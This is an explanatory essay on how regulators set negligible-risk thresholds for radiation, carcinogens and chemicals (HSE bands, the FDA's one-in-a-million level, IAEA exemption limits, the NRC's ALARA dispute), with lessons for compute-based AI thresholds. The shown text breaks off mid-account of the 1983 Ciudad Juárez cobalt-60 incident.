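# Setting Negligible-Risk Thresholds for AI Development: Lessons from Radiation, Carcinogens and Chemicals

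## What a negligible-risk threshold is

A negligible-risk threshold is a level of risk that a regulator treats as too small to justify control. Lawyers and risk analysts also call it a *de minimis* level, after the Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Regulators of radiation, carcinogens and industrial chemicals have used such levels for decades because almost everything carries some risk, and no agency could license all of it. For example, many household smoke detectors and some luminous watches contain a little radioactive material, and regulators have to decide that their owners don't need a licence.

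"Control" here means special duties beyond ordinary law, such as licensing, safety testing, reporting or security requirements. An activity below the threshold is exempt only from those duties. For example, a smoke detector exempt from radiation law must still meet fire safety rules.

Legislators writing rules for artificial intelligence face a similar problem. A few companies train very large general-purpose models, while many more people train or adapt small ones. A law that put the same duties on everyone would mostly burden people who pose little danger, so AI laws also exempt some development. It is difficult to do this without exempting work that could, in rare cases, cause a catastrophe.

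### The negligible level and the safety limit

An activity that exceeds a safety limit must stop or change. The negligible-risk level is far lower. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, has a scheme that includes both. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (HSE, 2001) sorts risks into three bands, using a method HSE first developed for nuclear power stations.

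The top band is the *unacceptable* region, where HSE rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless it can be made safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. The middle band is the *tolerable* region. People put up with these risks for benefits such as jobs or electricity, and HSE expects whoever creates the risk to assess it properly, keep it as low as is reasonably practicable, and review it periodically. The bottom band is the *broadly acceptable* region, where risks are similar to those people ignore in daily life and HSE does not usually ask for further reductions.

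HSE sets these boundaries roughly in terms of the annual risk of death. The boundary between broadly acceptable and tolerable risk is one in a million. The upper limit of tolerable risk is one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk for the sake of wider society. For the public, the upper limit is therefore a hundred times the negligible level, and a risk of one in 100,000 a year falls between the two.

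Radiation rules have a similar gap between the legal limit and a trivial dose. The sievert (Sv) is the unit of radiation dose, weighted for biological harm. According to Scientific American's July 2026 article *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, the American limit for the public is one thousandth of a sievert (a millisievert) a year above background, and the average American receives about six times that from all natural and human-made sources. *Application of the Concept of Exemption*, a 2023 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), puts a trivial dose at around 10 microsieverts a year, a hundredth of the American limit.

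Regulators choose what to require between the two lines, and the United States is reconsidering its choice. American licensees have long had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" beneath the limit. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed removing that requirement. McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that the limits would stay and that facilities would take stricter measures as doses approached them. The commission's chairman denies that this lowers the standard. But the change would make it more important to set the limit correctly, because licensees would be under less pressure to reduce doses that are already well below it.

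Even when a risk falls in HSE's bottom band, British law obliges employers to reduce it wherever they reasonably can. HSE may also enforce safety rules firmly for risks below the one-in-a-million line. In the late 1990s, the use of gas killed roughly one person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain. HSE still enforced gas safety firmly because some landlords were skipping a simple annual check to save money, and their tenants, often young people, faced a higher risk than the national average.

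### Exclusion, exemption and clearance

Radiation law has three ways of leaving something unregulated. *Exclusion* covers exposures that no rule could usefully control, regardless of their size. The IAEA's examples include the radioactive potassium in everyone's body, cosmic rays at ground level and fallout from old atmospheric bomb tests.

*Exemption* is a decision, made in advance, that an activity covered by a law need not meet some or all of the law's requirements. It can be automatic for anything below a published threshold, or it can follow a safety assessment and come with conditions. Either way, the IAEA expects the exempt person to avoid changes that would invalidate the exemption, and to tell the regulator if such a change happens.

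*Clearance* comes later, when the regulator releases material it already controls, such as building materials that became radioactive inside a nuclear power plant.

The distinction is also useful for AI. A developer that never has to register because its model is small has an exemption. One that registers, passes a set of tests and is then released from supervision has something closer to clearance, and the regulator knows far more about its model.

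### Two grounds for exempting

One of the two ways a regulator can justify an exemption is to show that the risk is trivial. For this justification, the IAEA also requires that there be no appreciable likelihood of the risk becoming more than trivial, so the test covers accidents as well as normal operation.

The alternative ground for exemption is that control would bring too little benefit to be justified, whatever the dose. This ground can exempt much higher doses. For bulk material containing natural radioactivity, the IAEA has regulators consider exemptions case by case at around one millisievert a year, partly because controls on such material may bring no net benefit. That dose is comparable to typical doses from natural background and about a hundred times the dose the IAEA treats as trivial.

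An exemption on the second ground is therefore not a finding that the risk is small. A legislature that frees small AI companies from a testing duty because they cannot afford it may well be making sensible policy, but it has not shown that the risk is negligible. Even the cost-based ground depends on what the testing would have achieved, which cannot be judged from a company's budget.

### Small for each activity, large in total

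So far "risk" has mostly meant *individual risk*, the chance that a given person is harmed, usually per year or per lifetime. *Collective risk* is the expected harm summed over everyone exposed. *Tail risk* is a small chance of very large harm. An activity can have a low individual risk but high collective and tail risks.

Suppose a regulator exempts 10,000 industrial sites. Each site has a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that would kill all 1,000 people living nearby, and no two sites threaten the same people. Every resident then faces an individual risk of one in a million a year, right at HSE's lower line. The expected toll is:

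10,000 sites × 1/1,000,000 per year × 1,000 deaths = 10 deaths per year

Hardly any year would be close to that average. If the sites fail independently, about 99 years in 100 would have no deaths, and the remaining year would have a thousand. If 100,000 people lived near each site and an accident killed all of them, the individual risk would still be one in a million, but the expected toll would rise to 1,000 deaths a year. Both cases would get the same result under a threshold based only on individual risk.

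HSE acknowledges that a low average risk to each person can add up to a total that society will not accept. For a single major industrial site, it also proposes treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. Each site in the example is well below that limit. All 10,000 together would produce such an accident about once a century, which is fifty times the limit, but the limit applies to each site separately.

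Regulators normally estimate radiation risk with the *linear no-threshold model*, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is entirely safe. If each sievert adds a risk *k*, a person who receives a dose *d* has an extra risk of *k* × *d*, and the expected number of extra cancers in a population is *k* times the sum of everybody's doses. A million people who receive 10 microsieverts each and 10,000 people who receive one millisievert each both receive a total of 10 sieverts. Under this model, the expected number of extra cancers is the same in both groups, although each member of the first group receives only a trivial dose.

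Under the model, there is also no natural place to set the negligible level. Risk reaches zero only at zero dose, so someone has to choose how small a risk to disregard. If a safe dose did exist, doses below it would cause no harm, however many people received them, and much of the worry about total harm would go away.

The model is still disputed. A May 2025 executive order called it flawed and told the NRC to reconsider it. The commission kept it, saying that no "consensus-supported, regulation ready alternative" existed. Scientific American reports that recent large studies of nuclear workers suggest that cancer risk increases even at doses below one millisievert.

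### Training compute

AI has no equivalent of the sievert. Developers can instead count *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The totals are so large that people compare them by order of magnitude (power of ten), and it is easy to forget how far apart these are. For example, 10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25 FLOP.

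A compute threshold is also, roughly, a threshold on money and hardware. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, running without a break, would finish a training run of 10^22 FLOP in about four months. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take the same chip more than 300 years, so a developer would have to spread the work over many chips. Ten thousand of them would need just under twelve days for that run and nearly four months for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

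Compute is easy to measure, so it serves as a *proxy*, or stand-in, for risk, which is hard to measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and gives the number of users as another quantity that a law could use. The report is about *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A compute threshold is meant to cover those models and exclude the rest.

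Radiation dose is also a proxy, but a better one than FLOP. The linear no-threshold model, though contested, gives a formula for calculating expected harm from dose. No accepted formula exists for calculating the probability of a disaster from FLOP.

### The working parts of an exemption

A rule that exempts people from special controls needs more than one number. It has seven parts, listed roughly in the order a regulator has to settle them.

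1. The regulator chooses a *risk level* to treat as negligible, such as HSE's one in a million a year.
2. It picks a *proxy* that an inspector can measure, since nobody can measure risk directly. Radioactivity, tonnes of a chemical and training compute all serve this purpose.
3. It sets an *exemption limit*, the amount of the proxy below which the duties fall away. The IAEA's limits differ by substance: a billion becquerels (radioactive decays per second) for tritium, a form of hydrogen, but only 100,000 for cobalt-60.
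4. It draws up an *exclusion list* of things that may never use the exemption, however small the amount, which is a different matter from the "exclusion" of cosmic rays. The IAEA refuses exemption for deliberately adding radioactive substances to food, or needlessly adding them to toys and jewellery.
5. It writes an *aggregation rule*, because otherwise anyone could split a large activity into small exempt ones. Under the IAEA guide, a facility must count the radioactivity at all its locations together, and a bulk load may not pass as several moderate ones.
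6. It decides on a *treatment of rare catastrophes*, which a limit based on normal operation may miss. The IAEA offers a separate criterion for unlikely scenarios, a maximum of one millisievert in a year, and this caps the size of the harm as well as its probability.
7. It provides for *review*, including the power to revise or revoke an exemption. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to be able to replace the metric itself, since updating the number may not be enough.

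## How regulators chose a level of risk to call negligible

The linear no-threshold model assumes that any dose carries some risk, so regulators have to choose a level of risk to call negligible. The best-known level in American law, one in a million, comes from a dispute over cattle drugs.

### One in a million

To find out whether a chemical causes cancer, toxicologists give large doses to perhaps a hundred animals. A test of that size cannot detect a risk of one in a thousand, let alone one in a million, so they have to extrapolate from high doses to low ones and choose the level of risk at which to stop. Mantel and Bryan (1961) proposed a method for extrapolating and defined "virtual safety" as a cancer risk of one in 100 million, with 99 percent statistical assurance. They offered no derivation and described the figure as arbitrary.

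The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed a figure for negligible risk because better chemistry had made a law it enforced unworkable. Congress banned carcinogenic food additives in 1958, then in 1962 allowed carcinogenic drugs for farm animals as long as no residue was found in the meat. Stello (1988), in *Bases for De Minimis Policy Development by Other Agencies*, a memo for the NRC, explained that detection improved so fast that approved tests soon became obsolete, and that the new tests showed no drug ever leaves an animal's tissues completely. In the early 1970s chemists found diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that farmers used to fatten cattle, in beef liver. The FDA decided that a test need only detect residues that posed more than an insignificant risk of cancer, which meant it had to define how much risk was insignificant.

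In 1973 the FDA proposed Mantel and Bryan's level, a lifetime cancer risk of one in 100 million. Many commenters called this needlessly strict, and the agency came to agree and moved to one in a million. In a 1979 notice, extracts of which appear in *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, it argued that the level should be as high as possible without significantly increasing human cancer risk, so that farmers could use the drugs Congress had allowed. This explains why the FDA relaxed the level, but not why it chose one in a million over one in 100,000, which might also have met that standard.

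Regulators then applied the number well beyond meat. By 1988, according to Stello, agencies cleaning up hazardous waste sites were accepting lifetime cancer risks between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million, with one in a million as the target. Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, objected to using one in a million at these sites. She and a colleague telephoned state and federal agencies that relied on it, and none of the officials they reached knew where it came from.

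California chose a level ten times higher than one in a million. Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to a listed carcinogen, unless the exposure poses "no significant risk". State regulations define that as at most one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people over a 70-year lifetime of exposure. The business has to prove that the exemption applies. It may use a higher level where public health considerations support one, such as for chemicals formed by cooking food.

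Britain's HSE also uses one in a million, but per year. HSE argued that this is tiny compared with the risk of death from all causes, which averages about one in a hundred per year over a lifetime, and that people accept similar or greater risks from gas, electricity and air travel. Someone exposed to this one-in-a-million risk every year for 70 years has a total risk of about one in 14,000, 70 times the FDA's level.

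### Ten microsieverts a year

Radiation regulators already had an estimate of cancer risk per sievert, so they could choose a level of risk and calculate the corresponding dose. Experts from the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency did this in Vienna in March 1988. Their work led to the IAEA's *Principles for the Exemption of Radiation Sources and Practices from Regulatory Control* (1988), or Safety Series 89, which the IAEA describes as a first international consensus on the subject. The draft from the last day of the meeting, which Cunningham (1988) passed to his NRC colleagues in *International Guidance on the De Minimis Issue*, sets out the reasoning step by step.

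The experts began with behaviour. It was a common view, they wrote, that few people would spend their own money to reduce an annual risk of death of one in 100,000, and that even fewer would do so at one in a million. Most earlier proposals for a trivial level lay between one in a million and one in 10 million a year. The experts assumed that each sievert carried a risk of about 1 percent, mainly of fatal cancer, and divided:

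1/10,000,000 per year ÷ 0.01 per Sv = 10 microsieverts per year

1/1,000,000 per year ÷ 0.01 per Sv = 100 microsieverts per year

They then derived a second range from natural background radiation, which they put at about two millisieverts a year. One to a few percent of that is 20 to 100 microsieverts, which overlaps with the first range. They concluded that a dose of a few tens of microsieverts a year was trivial. But one person might receive doses from several exempt sources at once, so they suggested allotting about 10 microsieverts a year to each source.

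Estimates of the risk have since gone up. Public Health England, in *Ionising radiation estimation of cancer risk at low doses*, traces the British increase to a 1987 review of new studies, and other national and international bodies reached similar conclusions within a few years. With today's figure of about 5 percent per sievert for fatal cancer, the calculation becomes:

0.00001 Sv per year × 0.05 per Sv = 0.0000005 per year, or 5 in 10 million

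So the dose stayed at 10 microsieverts while its estimated risk rose fivefold. The new risk is still within the range the experts started from. But if they divided that range by the new estimate of 5 percent per sievert, the total dose they considered trivial would fall to between 2 and 20 microsieverts a year. Anyone who received 10 microsieverts a year from each of three exempt sources would exceed the top of that range.

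Other bodies chose different levels. Slides from an NRC briefing in May 1988, filed with Stello's memo, list Canada's level for waste disposal as 50 microsieverts a year and the US Environmental Protection Agency's as 40 for each waste stream. Britain's radiation protection board used 50 microsieverts a year for all sources together and 5 for any single source.

The table puts the levels in the same units, assuming 70 years of exposure. The FDA and California levels cover all cancer cases, HSE's covers deaths, and the radiation level covers only fatal cancers.

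| Who set it | Level as stated | Risk per year | Risk over 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantel and Bryan | 1 in 100 million per lifetime | 1 in 7 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| FDA | 1 in a million per lifetime | 1 in 70 million | 1 in a million |
| California | 1 in 100,000 per lifetime | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| IAEA | 10 microsieverts a year | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 29,000 |
| HSE | 1 in a million per year | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 |

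HSE's level is about 7,000 times Mantel and Bryan's. Some of the gap reflects different purposes, since a ban on a drug residue and a guideline for workplace inspectors have different consequences. Even so, nobody could derive a figure of this kind from the science alone.

### The benzene decision

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit for benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million in workplace air to one. The US Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the benzene decision. Four justices held in the leading opinion that OSHA first had to show that the old limit left workers facing a "significant risk".

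In the US Supreme Court's 1980 benzene case, the plurality gave two examples of how to judge whether a risk is significant. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant. But a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant, and act on it, if regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2 percent benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal. Chief Justice Burger added in a separate opinion that the statute let OSHA choose not to regulate *de minimis* risks.

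The two examples differ by a factor of a million, and the justices left OSHA to choose a level between them. The one-in-a-billion risk is also for a single drink of water, while the other is for repeated exposure. A person who has five drinks of water a day for 70 years has about 128,000 drinks, which at one in a billion each gives a total risk of around one in 8,000. That is higher than anything in the table.

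*Climate Change Versus the Benzene Case* (Legal Planet, 2009) objected that nothing in the statute really supported the demand for numbers. Where the science is uncertain, such a demand can force an agency to choose between doing nothing and pretending to know more than it does. The justices had tried to allow for this by writing that OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions. OSHA did produce the numbers and adopted the limit of one part per million again in 1987, after workers had spent seven years under the old limit. An AI regulator would find the same demand much harder to meet because it would have no accepted formula to work from.

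The burden of proof may matter more than the numerical threshold, because whoever bears it will usually lose when the evidence is limited. Since the benzene decision, OSHA has had to prove that a risk is significant, whereas in California the business has to prove that the risk is not significant.

### Are these risks really negligible?

Regulators have defended their levels in three ways. One is to argue that people ignore such risks in their own lives, as both HSE and the Vienna experts did. The experts acknowledged that the evidence for this was weak, because few people have a sense of the size of small risks and people have little opportunity to show what they would pay to avoid them. Whatever the level, some people would probably still feel they needed more protection.

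Another difficulty is consent. Someone who cooks with gas gets a meal in return for the risk, but someone who lives beside a landfill may get nothing and probably wasn't asked. The usual reply is that requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk would give each person a veto over almost everything. This seems right for risks of one in 10 million if the activity has some purpose, and the Vienna draft lets authorities prohibit frivolous uses of radioactive material even when the doses are trivial. HSE's figures are harder to reconcile with a concern for consent. Its upper limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, who at least took the job, but its negligible level is the same for both.

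Exposure is also unequal, so a few people can receive far more than everyone else even when the average is low. The experts therefore calculated the dose to the most exposed group, such as the workers at a landfill that takes slightly radioactive waste, instead of the population average. This accounts for differences in dose but not in sensitivity, because the risk factor of 1 percent per sievert was an average over age and sex.

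The comparison with natural background has other problems. Gonzalez and Anderer (1989) put the average natural dose at 2.4 millisieverts a year. At 5 percent per sievert, that carries a risk of fatal cancer of about one in 8,000 a year, more than a hundred times HSE's negligible level, so a natural dose can still do a lot of harm. People don't always accept natural doses either. About half of the average dose comes from radon, a gas that collects inside houses, and the Vienna experts noted that authorities were already considering controls on it. The experts also accepted that, under the linear model, an extra 10 microsieverts adds the same risk whether a person's background dose is high or low, so it is hard to see why the size of the background should matter.

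A better version of the argument relies on variation in background radiation. Most people receive a natural dose of between one and five millisieverts a year, and they do not check radiation levels before moving house. If a difference of one millisievert a year does not affect where they choose to live, a regulator who spends money to spare them a hundredth of that is probably not doing what they want. But this is another argument from behaviour, and it depends on people knowing about the variation, which most do not. AI regulators could not use it either, because there is no natural background level of AI risk.

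The remaining defence is that control would cost more than it saved. The Vienna experts estimated that a formal study of how far to reduce a source's doses would cost at least several thousand dollars. The IAEA then set a minimum value of a few thousand dollars on avoiding one person-sievert (a sievert of dose, summed over everyone exposed). If an activity produced no more than about one person-sievert a year, the study alone could cost more than the harm it might prevent. The experts said only that such doses were already as low as it made sense to go, not that they were of no concern.

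This is the strongest of the three defences because it compares what a rule costs with what it achieves. Its result depends, however, on how much spending per unit of dose is considered reasonable. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reports that the NRC now gives $5,200 per person-rem, or $520,000 per person-sievert, as an example of a reasonable cost. At that price, a study costing several thousand dollars would be well worth doing for one person-sievert, even after allowing for inflation, so the argument would justify exempting only much smaller collective doses. The argument also ignores the fact that the operator and the regulator save money while people living nearby bear the risk.

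### The American dispute over low doses

All the radiation figures above assume the linear model, which critics have been trying for years to get the NRC to abandon. In 2015, petitioners asked the commission to drop the model, arguing that low doses are good for people, a theory known as *hormesis*. They wanted to raise the annual limit for workers from 50 to 100 millisieverts and the limit for the public from 1 to 100. The NRC refused in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for hormesis.

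In the executive order of May 2025, President Trump also told the commission to consider "determinate" limits. Under these, a licensee that kept doses below a fixed number would have to do little else. Such limits would make sense if cancer had a threshold dose, as radiation damage to the skin does. In July 2026 the NRC concluded that there was no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer. It cited a 2020 analysis of low-dose studies, which found that any threshold would be no higher than 10 millisieverts, a fifth of what a worker may receive in a year.

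The evidence at low doses is poor because cancer is so common. About 20 percent of Americans will die of a solid cancer anyway, which makes a small effect of radiation very hard to detect. Large studies of radiation workers do support a linear relationship for some cancers, according to *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (Nuclear News, 2026). Critics such as the Cato Institute trace the model to the geneticist Hermann Muller's work on fruit flies and call the early evidence weak. That evidence may have been weak, but the model no longer depends on it. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, broadly approves of the NRC's response but pointed out that the commission had not acknowledged key studies that support the model.

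The commission objects to the requirement built on the model, which is to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In its view, this has become a demand to keep reducing doses "without a reasonable stopping point". The commission also argues, correctly, that the margin of error at very low doses includes zero risk. But the margin also includes risks higher than the model predicts, so this is not much of a reason to expect less harm than predicted.

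The NRC would replace ALARA with specific duties at specific doses. Licensees would not have to analyse doses to the public that they expected to be below 250 microsieverts a year. They would still need a licence and have to obey the limits, so this is not an exemption in the IAEA's sense. In practice, though, it would create a new threshold for analysis, at 25 times the dose the IAEA calls trivial. At 5 percent per sievert, that dose corresponds to a risk of one in 80,000 a year.

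The commission would also raise the level at which it expects licensees to consider reducing their radioactive releases, from 100 to 250 microsieverts a year. It estimates that someone exposed at the new level for 70 years would have a 0.09 percent risk of fatal cancer, up from 0.04 percent at the old level. That is about one in 1,100, close to the Supreme Court's example of a risk that a reasonable person might well consider significant. Few people would receive nearly that much radiation, but the risk at the new level is far above one in a million.

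In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the commission had confirmed the science behind the linear model while weakening the protections based on it. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, likes the idea of graded duties but told Nuclear News that some of the changes might just replace one kind of subjectivity with another.

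The rule was still a proposal when Brumfiel (2026) reported on it in late August in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*. Speakers at a meeting that AIP covered expected final rules in November. The Department of Energy had already dropped ALARA from the rules for its own reactors.

The NRC expects the changes to save industry and regulators a total of about $10.5 million a year. Bahadori called industry's share "quite small" and thought that even a slight increase in workers' doses might cancel it out, because workers might demand more pay. At the commission's own example of a reasonable cost, $520,000 per person-sievert, an increase of 20 person-sieverts a year, or 0.2 millisieverts for each of 100,000 workers, would also cancel out the entire saving.

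## Turning a risk level into a limit: the radiation method

Regulators have to convert their trivial dose of 10 microsieverts a year into a concentration that an inspector can measure, in becquerels per gram. An inspector can't measure the dose that a heap of rubble will give people over the next year, because it depends on whether the rubble ends up in a landfill, under a road or in a bedroom wall. Regulators need a separate limit for each radionuclide (radioactive form of an element), since a becquerel of one can do far more harm than a becquerel of another.

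The IAEA published a set of these limits in 2004, in *Application of the Concepts of Exclusion, Exemption and Clearance*. It published the calculations in 2005, in *Derivation of Activity Concentration Values for Exclusion, Exemption and Clearance*. Two newer guides have since replaced the 2004 one, but the limits remain in GSR Part 3, the agency's basic safety standards.

### From a dose to a concentration

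The IAEA first listed the ways people might come into contact with slightly radioactive material that nobody controlled any more. It reviewed many cases from around the world and found that a few situations produced the highest doses for many radionuclides. In some, workers bury the material in a landfill, melt it in a foundry or drive a truckload of it. In others, residents eat vegetables from a contaminated garden, drink from a contaminated well or live in a house with the material in its concrete. In one, a small child plays on a square surfaced partly with the material and swallows 25 grams of dust a year.

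For each situation, the agency calculated the yearly dose from material containing one becquerel per gram. It added together the radiation from outside the body, the dust people breathe in and anything they swallow. Then it took the situation with the highest dose and divided:

limit = 10 microsieverts per year ÷ highest yearly dose from 1 becquerel per gram

It also ran the calculation with pessimistic assumptions and a higher permitted dose, and kept whichever limit was lower.

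Take cobalt-60, which hospitals have used to treat cancer. It gives off penetrating gamma rays, and the highest dose goes to someone living in a house built with it. The IAEA imagined a room of three metres by four, with two walls and a ceiling of concrete 20 centimetres thick. If all of that concrete contained one becquerel per gram, a person in the middle of the room would receive 0.794 microsieverts an hour. The agency assumed that the contaminated material made up a tenth of the concrete and that the resident spent 4,500 hours a year at home:

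0.794 microsieverts per hour × 4,500 hours × 0.1 = 357 microsieverts per year

Cobalt-60 loses half its radioactivity about every five years. Allowing for decay during 100 days of building work and the year that follows brings the dose down to 323 microsieverts, so the limit should be:

10 ÷ 323 = 0.031 becquerels per gram

The published limit is 0.1. The agency rounds to powers of ten because it doesn't think its models justify more precision, so anything between 0.03 and 0.3 becomes 0.1. A resident of the imagined house would receive about 32 microsieverts a year from material at the limit, three times the target but still within the "few tens" of microsieverts that the Vienna experts considered trivial. Under the pessimistic assumptions, in which the resident never goes out and half the concrete is contaminated, the same formula gives about 315 microsieverts a year.

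The limit for cobalt-60 would have been ten times stricter if the agency had assumed that people spend 4,700 hours a year at home instead of 4,500, which is about half an hour more a day. The result would then have fallen just below 0.03 and been rounded to 0.01. Since a tenfold difference in the law can depend on a guess about how long people spend indoors, it would be a mistake to read much into the exact figure.

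### Why the limits differ so much

The limits for bulk material range from 0.01 becquerels per gram for iodine-129 to 10,000 for germanium-71, a factor of a million. The table shows where some of this variation comes from. It gives the yearly dose in microsieverts from one becquerel per gram under the IAEA's realistic assumptions. It excludes well water and river fish, which the agency modelled separately.

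| Who is exposed | Cobalt-60 | Plutonium-239 | Tritium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landfill worker | 194 | 40 | 0.001 |
| Foundry worker | 4.8 | 6.7 | under 0.001 |
| Truck driver or similar worker | 9.4 | under 0.001 | 0 |
| Child living near a landfill | 1.2 | 0.35 | 0.075 |
| Adult living near a landfill | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.034 |
| Child living near a foundry | under 0.001 | 0.034 | under 0.001 |
| Resident of a contaminated house | 323 | 0.005 | 0 |
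| Child playing on a contaminated square | 20 | 2.4 | under 0.001 |
| **10 ÷ highest dose (becquerels per gram)** | 0.031 | 0.25 | 134 |
| **Published limit (becquerels per gram)** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 |

Cobalt-60 and plutonium-239 have the same limit for different reasons. Plutonium gives off mostly alpha particles, which cannot get through skin, so living between contaminated walls adds almost nothing to a person's dose. Breathing in the dust is dangerous because the particles then do damage inside the body, so the landfill worker's dose determines the limit. Tritium's radiation is so weak that it matters only when the tritium is inside the body, and even then a becquerel does little harm. The person who gets the highest dose from tritium is a child who eats food grown on contaminated land.

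Half-life also matters, and the method can give absurd results when it is short. Fluorine-18, which hospitals use in medical scans, loses half its radioactivity in under two hours. The realistic scenarios allow at least 30 days between the check on the material and the first exposure, by which time essentially nothing is left. On those assumptions, any concentration would be safe. Fresh material could still be unsafe to handle, but the scenarios leave out the laboratories and reactors where it is produced because those are already under regulatory control. The IAEA therefore capped its bulk limits at the existing limits for small amounts, which account for direct handling. For fluorine-18, the limit is 10 becquerels per gram.

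The agency abandoned this method for natural radioactivity. According to its appendix, the scenarios would have produced a limit of about 0.45 becquerels per gram, before rounding, for potassium-40, a natural form of potassium. The population-weighted average for soil is 0.42, so a limit near that level would have put much of the world's ordinary soil under radiation law without making anyone much safer. The agency instead looked at the range of concentrations in soils and ores and set limits between the two, at 10 becquerels per gram for potassium-40 and 1 for other natural radionuclides. Someone living in the imagined house would receive 220 microsieverts a year from potassium-40 at that limit, 22 times the trivial dose. This exemption rests on the second ground, that control would achieve too little.

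### Small amounts and bulk material

Small amounts, up to about a tonne, have their own, looser limits. *Background of Values Used for Exclusion, Exemption and Clearance* (Koželj and Slapar Borišek, 2022) describes how European experts derived them in the early 1990s. The experts considered 24 routes of exposure, covering normal use at work, accidents at work and disposal. These include spilling the material on one's hands, breathing the smoke when it burns, and swallowing an object from a landfill.

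For cobalt-60 the result was 10 becquerels per gram, a hundred times the bulk limit. The limit is higher because a tonne of rubble is not enough to build a house, which rules out the scenario that dominates the bulk calculation. The worst remaining case is a worker near a cubic metre of the material. Regulators saw the need for a separate bulk table only later, when they began dismantling nuclear plants and had to decide what to do with far larger quantities.

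The experts also set limits on the total radioactivity of an item, because a tiny but concentrated source can hurt someone who picks it up. The limit of 100,000 becquerels for cobalt-60 comes from the dose to a worker's skin.

For accidents, the experts multiplied the dose by an assumed probability of one in 100 a year. Koželj and Slapar Borišek admit that such inputs are "necessarily arbitrary to some degree". If the true probability were one in ten, the calculated dose would be ten times higher, and any limit set by an accident would be ten times lower. The physics in these calculations is much better established than the guesses about what people will do.

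### Smoke detectors

The radioactive material in a household smoke detector is a speck of americium-241, typically about 37,000 becquerels. Its radiation makes the air in a small chamber conduct electricity. Smoke weakens the current, which sets off the alarm.

The general limit for americium-241 is 10,000 becquerels, and an ordinary detector contains almost four times that. The limit comes from the disposal scenario, in which a member of the public accidentally inhales americium from a landfill. Someone could easily inhale loose powder this way, but a detector holds its americium in a metal foil, which makes inhalation much less likely. Regulators therefore assess the whole product instead of relying on the general limit.

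One test limits the dose rate in ordinary use. According to Koželj and Slapar Borišek, European rules for devices with sealed sources allow no more than one microsievert an hour at ten centimetres from any surface a person can reach. Actual doses in the home are far lower because the detectors are on the ceiling, away from people. A 2001 NRC review estimated that someone with two detectors at home receives less than 0.02 microsieverts a year, which is less than a five-hundredth of the trivial dose.

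Fire and disposal are harder to assess because both can damage the foil. An assessment has to cover the routes of exposure that the European experts listed. In a fire, people can inhale radioactive material with the smoke or get it on their skin, and the debris can irradiate anyone nearby. After disposal, someone at the landfill may breathe in contaminated dust, or pick up or swallow the source. Under American law, the manufacturer has to do this assessment and needs a licence so that its customers do not. It has to estimate the doses from use and disposal, and show that the seal is unlikely to fail in a way that would give anyone a large dose.

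This division of work seems sensible. There are few manufacturers and they know how they built the product, whereas a householder could not assess the foil and a regulator could not inspect every home. However, the assessment covers one detector at a time, and Koželj and Slapar Borišek point out that the collective dose from all of them may be substantial.

### Routes missing from the list

The worst route sets the limit, so adding a route to the list can lower the limit but never raise it. A route the experts forget can therefore make the limit too lenient. They can allow for an uncertain number by choosing a cautious value, but a route nobody has thought of is counted as zero risk.

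Iodine-129 shows how large the error can be. It lasts for millions of years, gives off little penetrating radiation and moves easily through groundwater. Without the water routes, the IAEA's realistic calculation gives 3.3 becquerels per gram, which rounds to 10. The published limit, which takes account of wells and rivers, is 0.01. If the agency had left out the water routes, the limit would have been a thousand times too high, and nothing else in the calculation would have revealed the mistake.

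The agency says that its list covers "all plausible situations worldwide" but does not try to cover worst cases or situations that affect very few people. Both statements can be true only if "plausible" means fairly common. The agency also chose not to add together the doses of a landfill worker who lives in a contaminated house, relying on the margin it had already left for people exposed to several sources.

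Some known problems did not fit into a general calculation. When workers cut metal with a torch, radioactivity on its surface escapes into the air, and the dose can be several times what it would be if the same radioactivity were spread through the metal. The IAEA left this to national regulators, who may have to refuse to release metal that meets the published limit.

Other choices made the limits stricter. The agency thought that material in a landfill would be diluted about tenfold, but assumed no dilution for the landfill worker. One reason was that waste from dismantled nuclear plants might arrive undiluted. Another was public concern about plutonium and similar elements, whose limits would otherwise have been around 1 becquerel per gram instead of 0.1. The limit for plutonium therefore reflects public opinion as well as dose, though that may have been wise.

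### Radioactive steel in Ciudad Juárez

In 1977 a private hospital in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, bought a second-hand cobalt-60 machine for treating cancer. The hospital never used it and stored it without the permits that Mexican law required. In late 1983 a hospital worker took the machine apart and sold it as scrap. Someone had broken open the capsule inside, which held about 6,000 tiny radioactive pellets, and some spilled out in the worker's truck and across the scrapyard. Foundries melted others with scrap and turned the metal into table legs and reinforcing bars for concrete.

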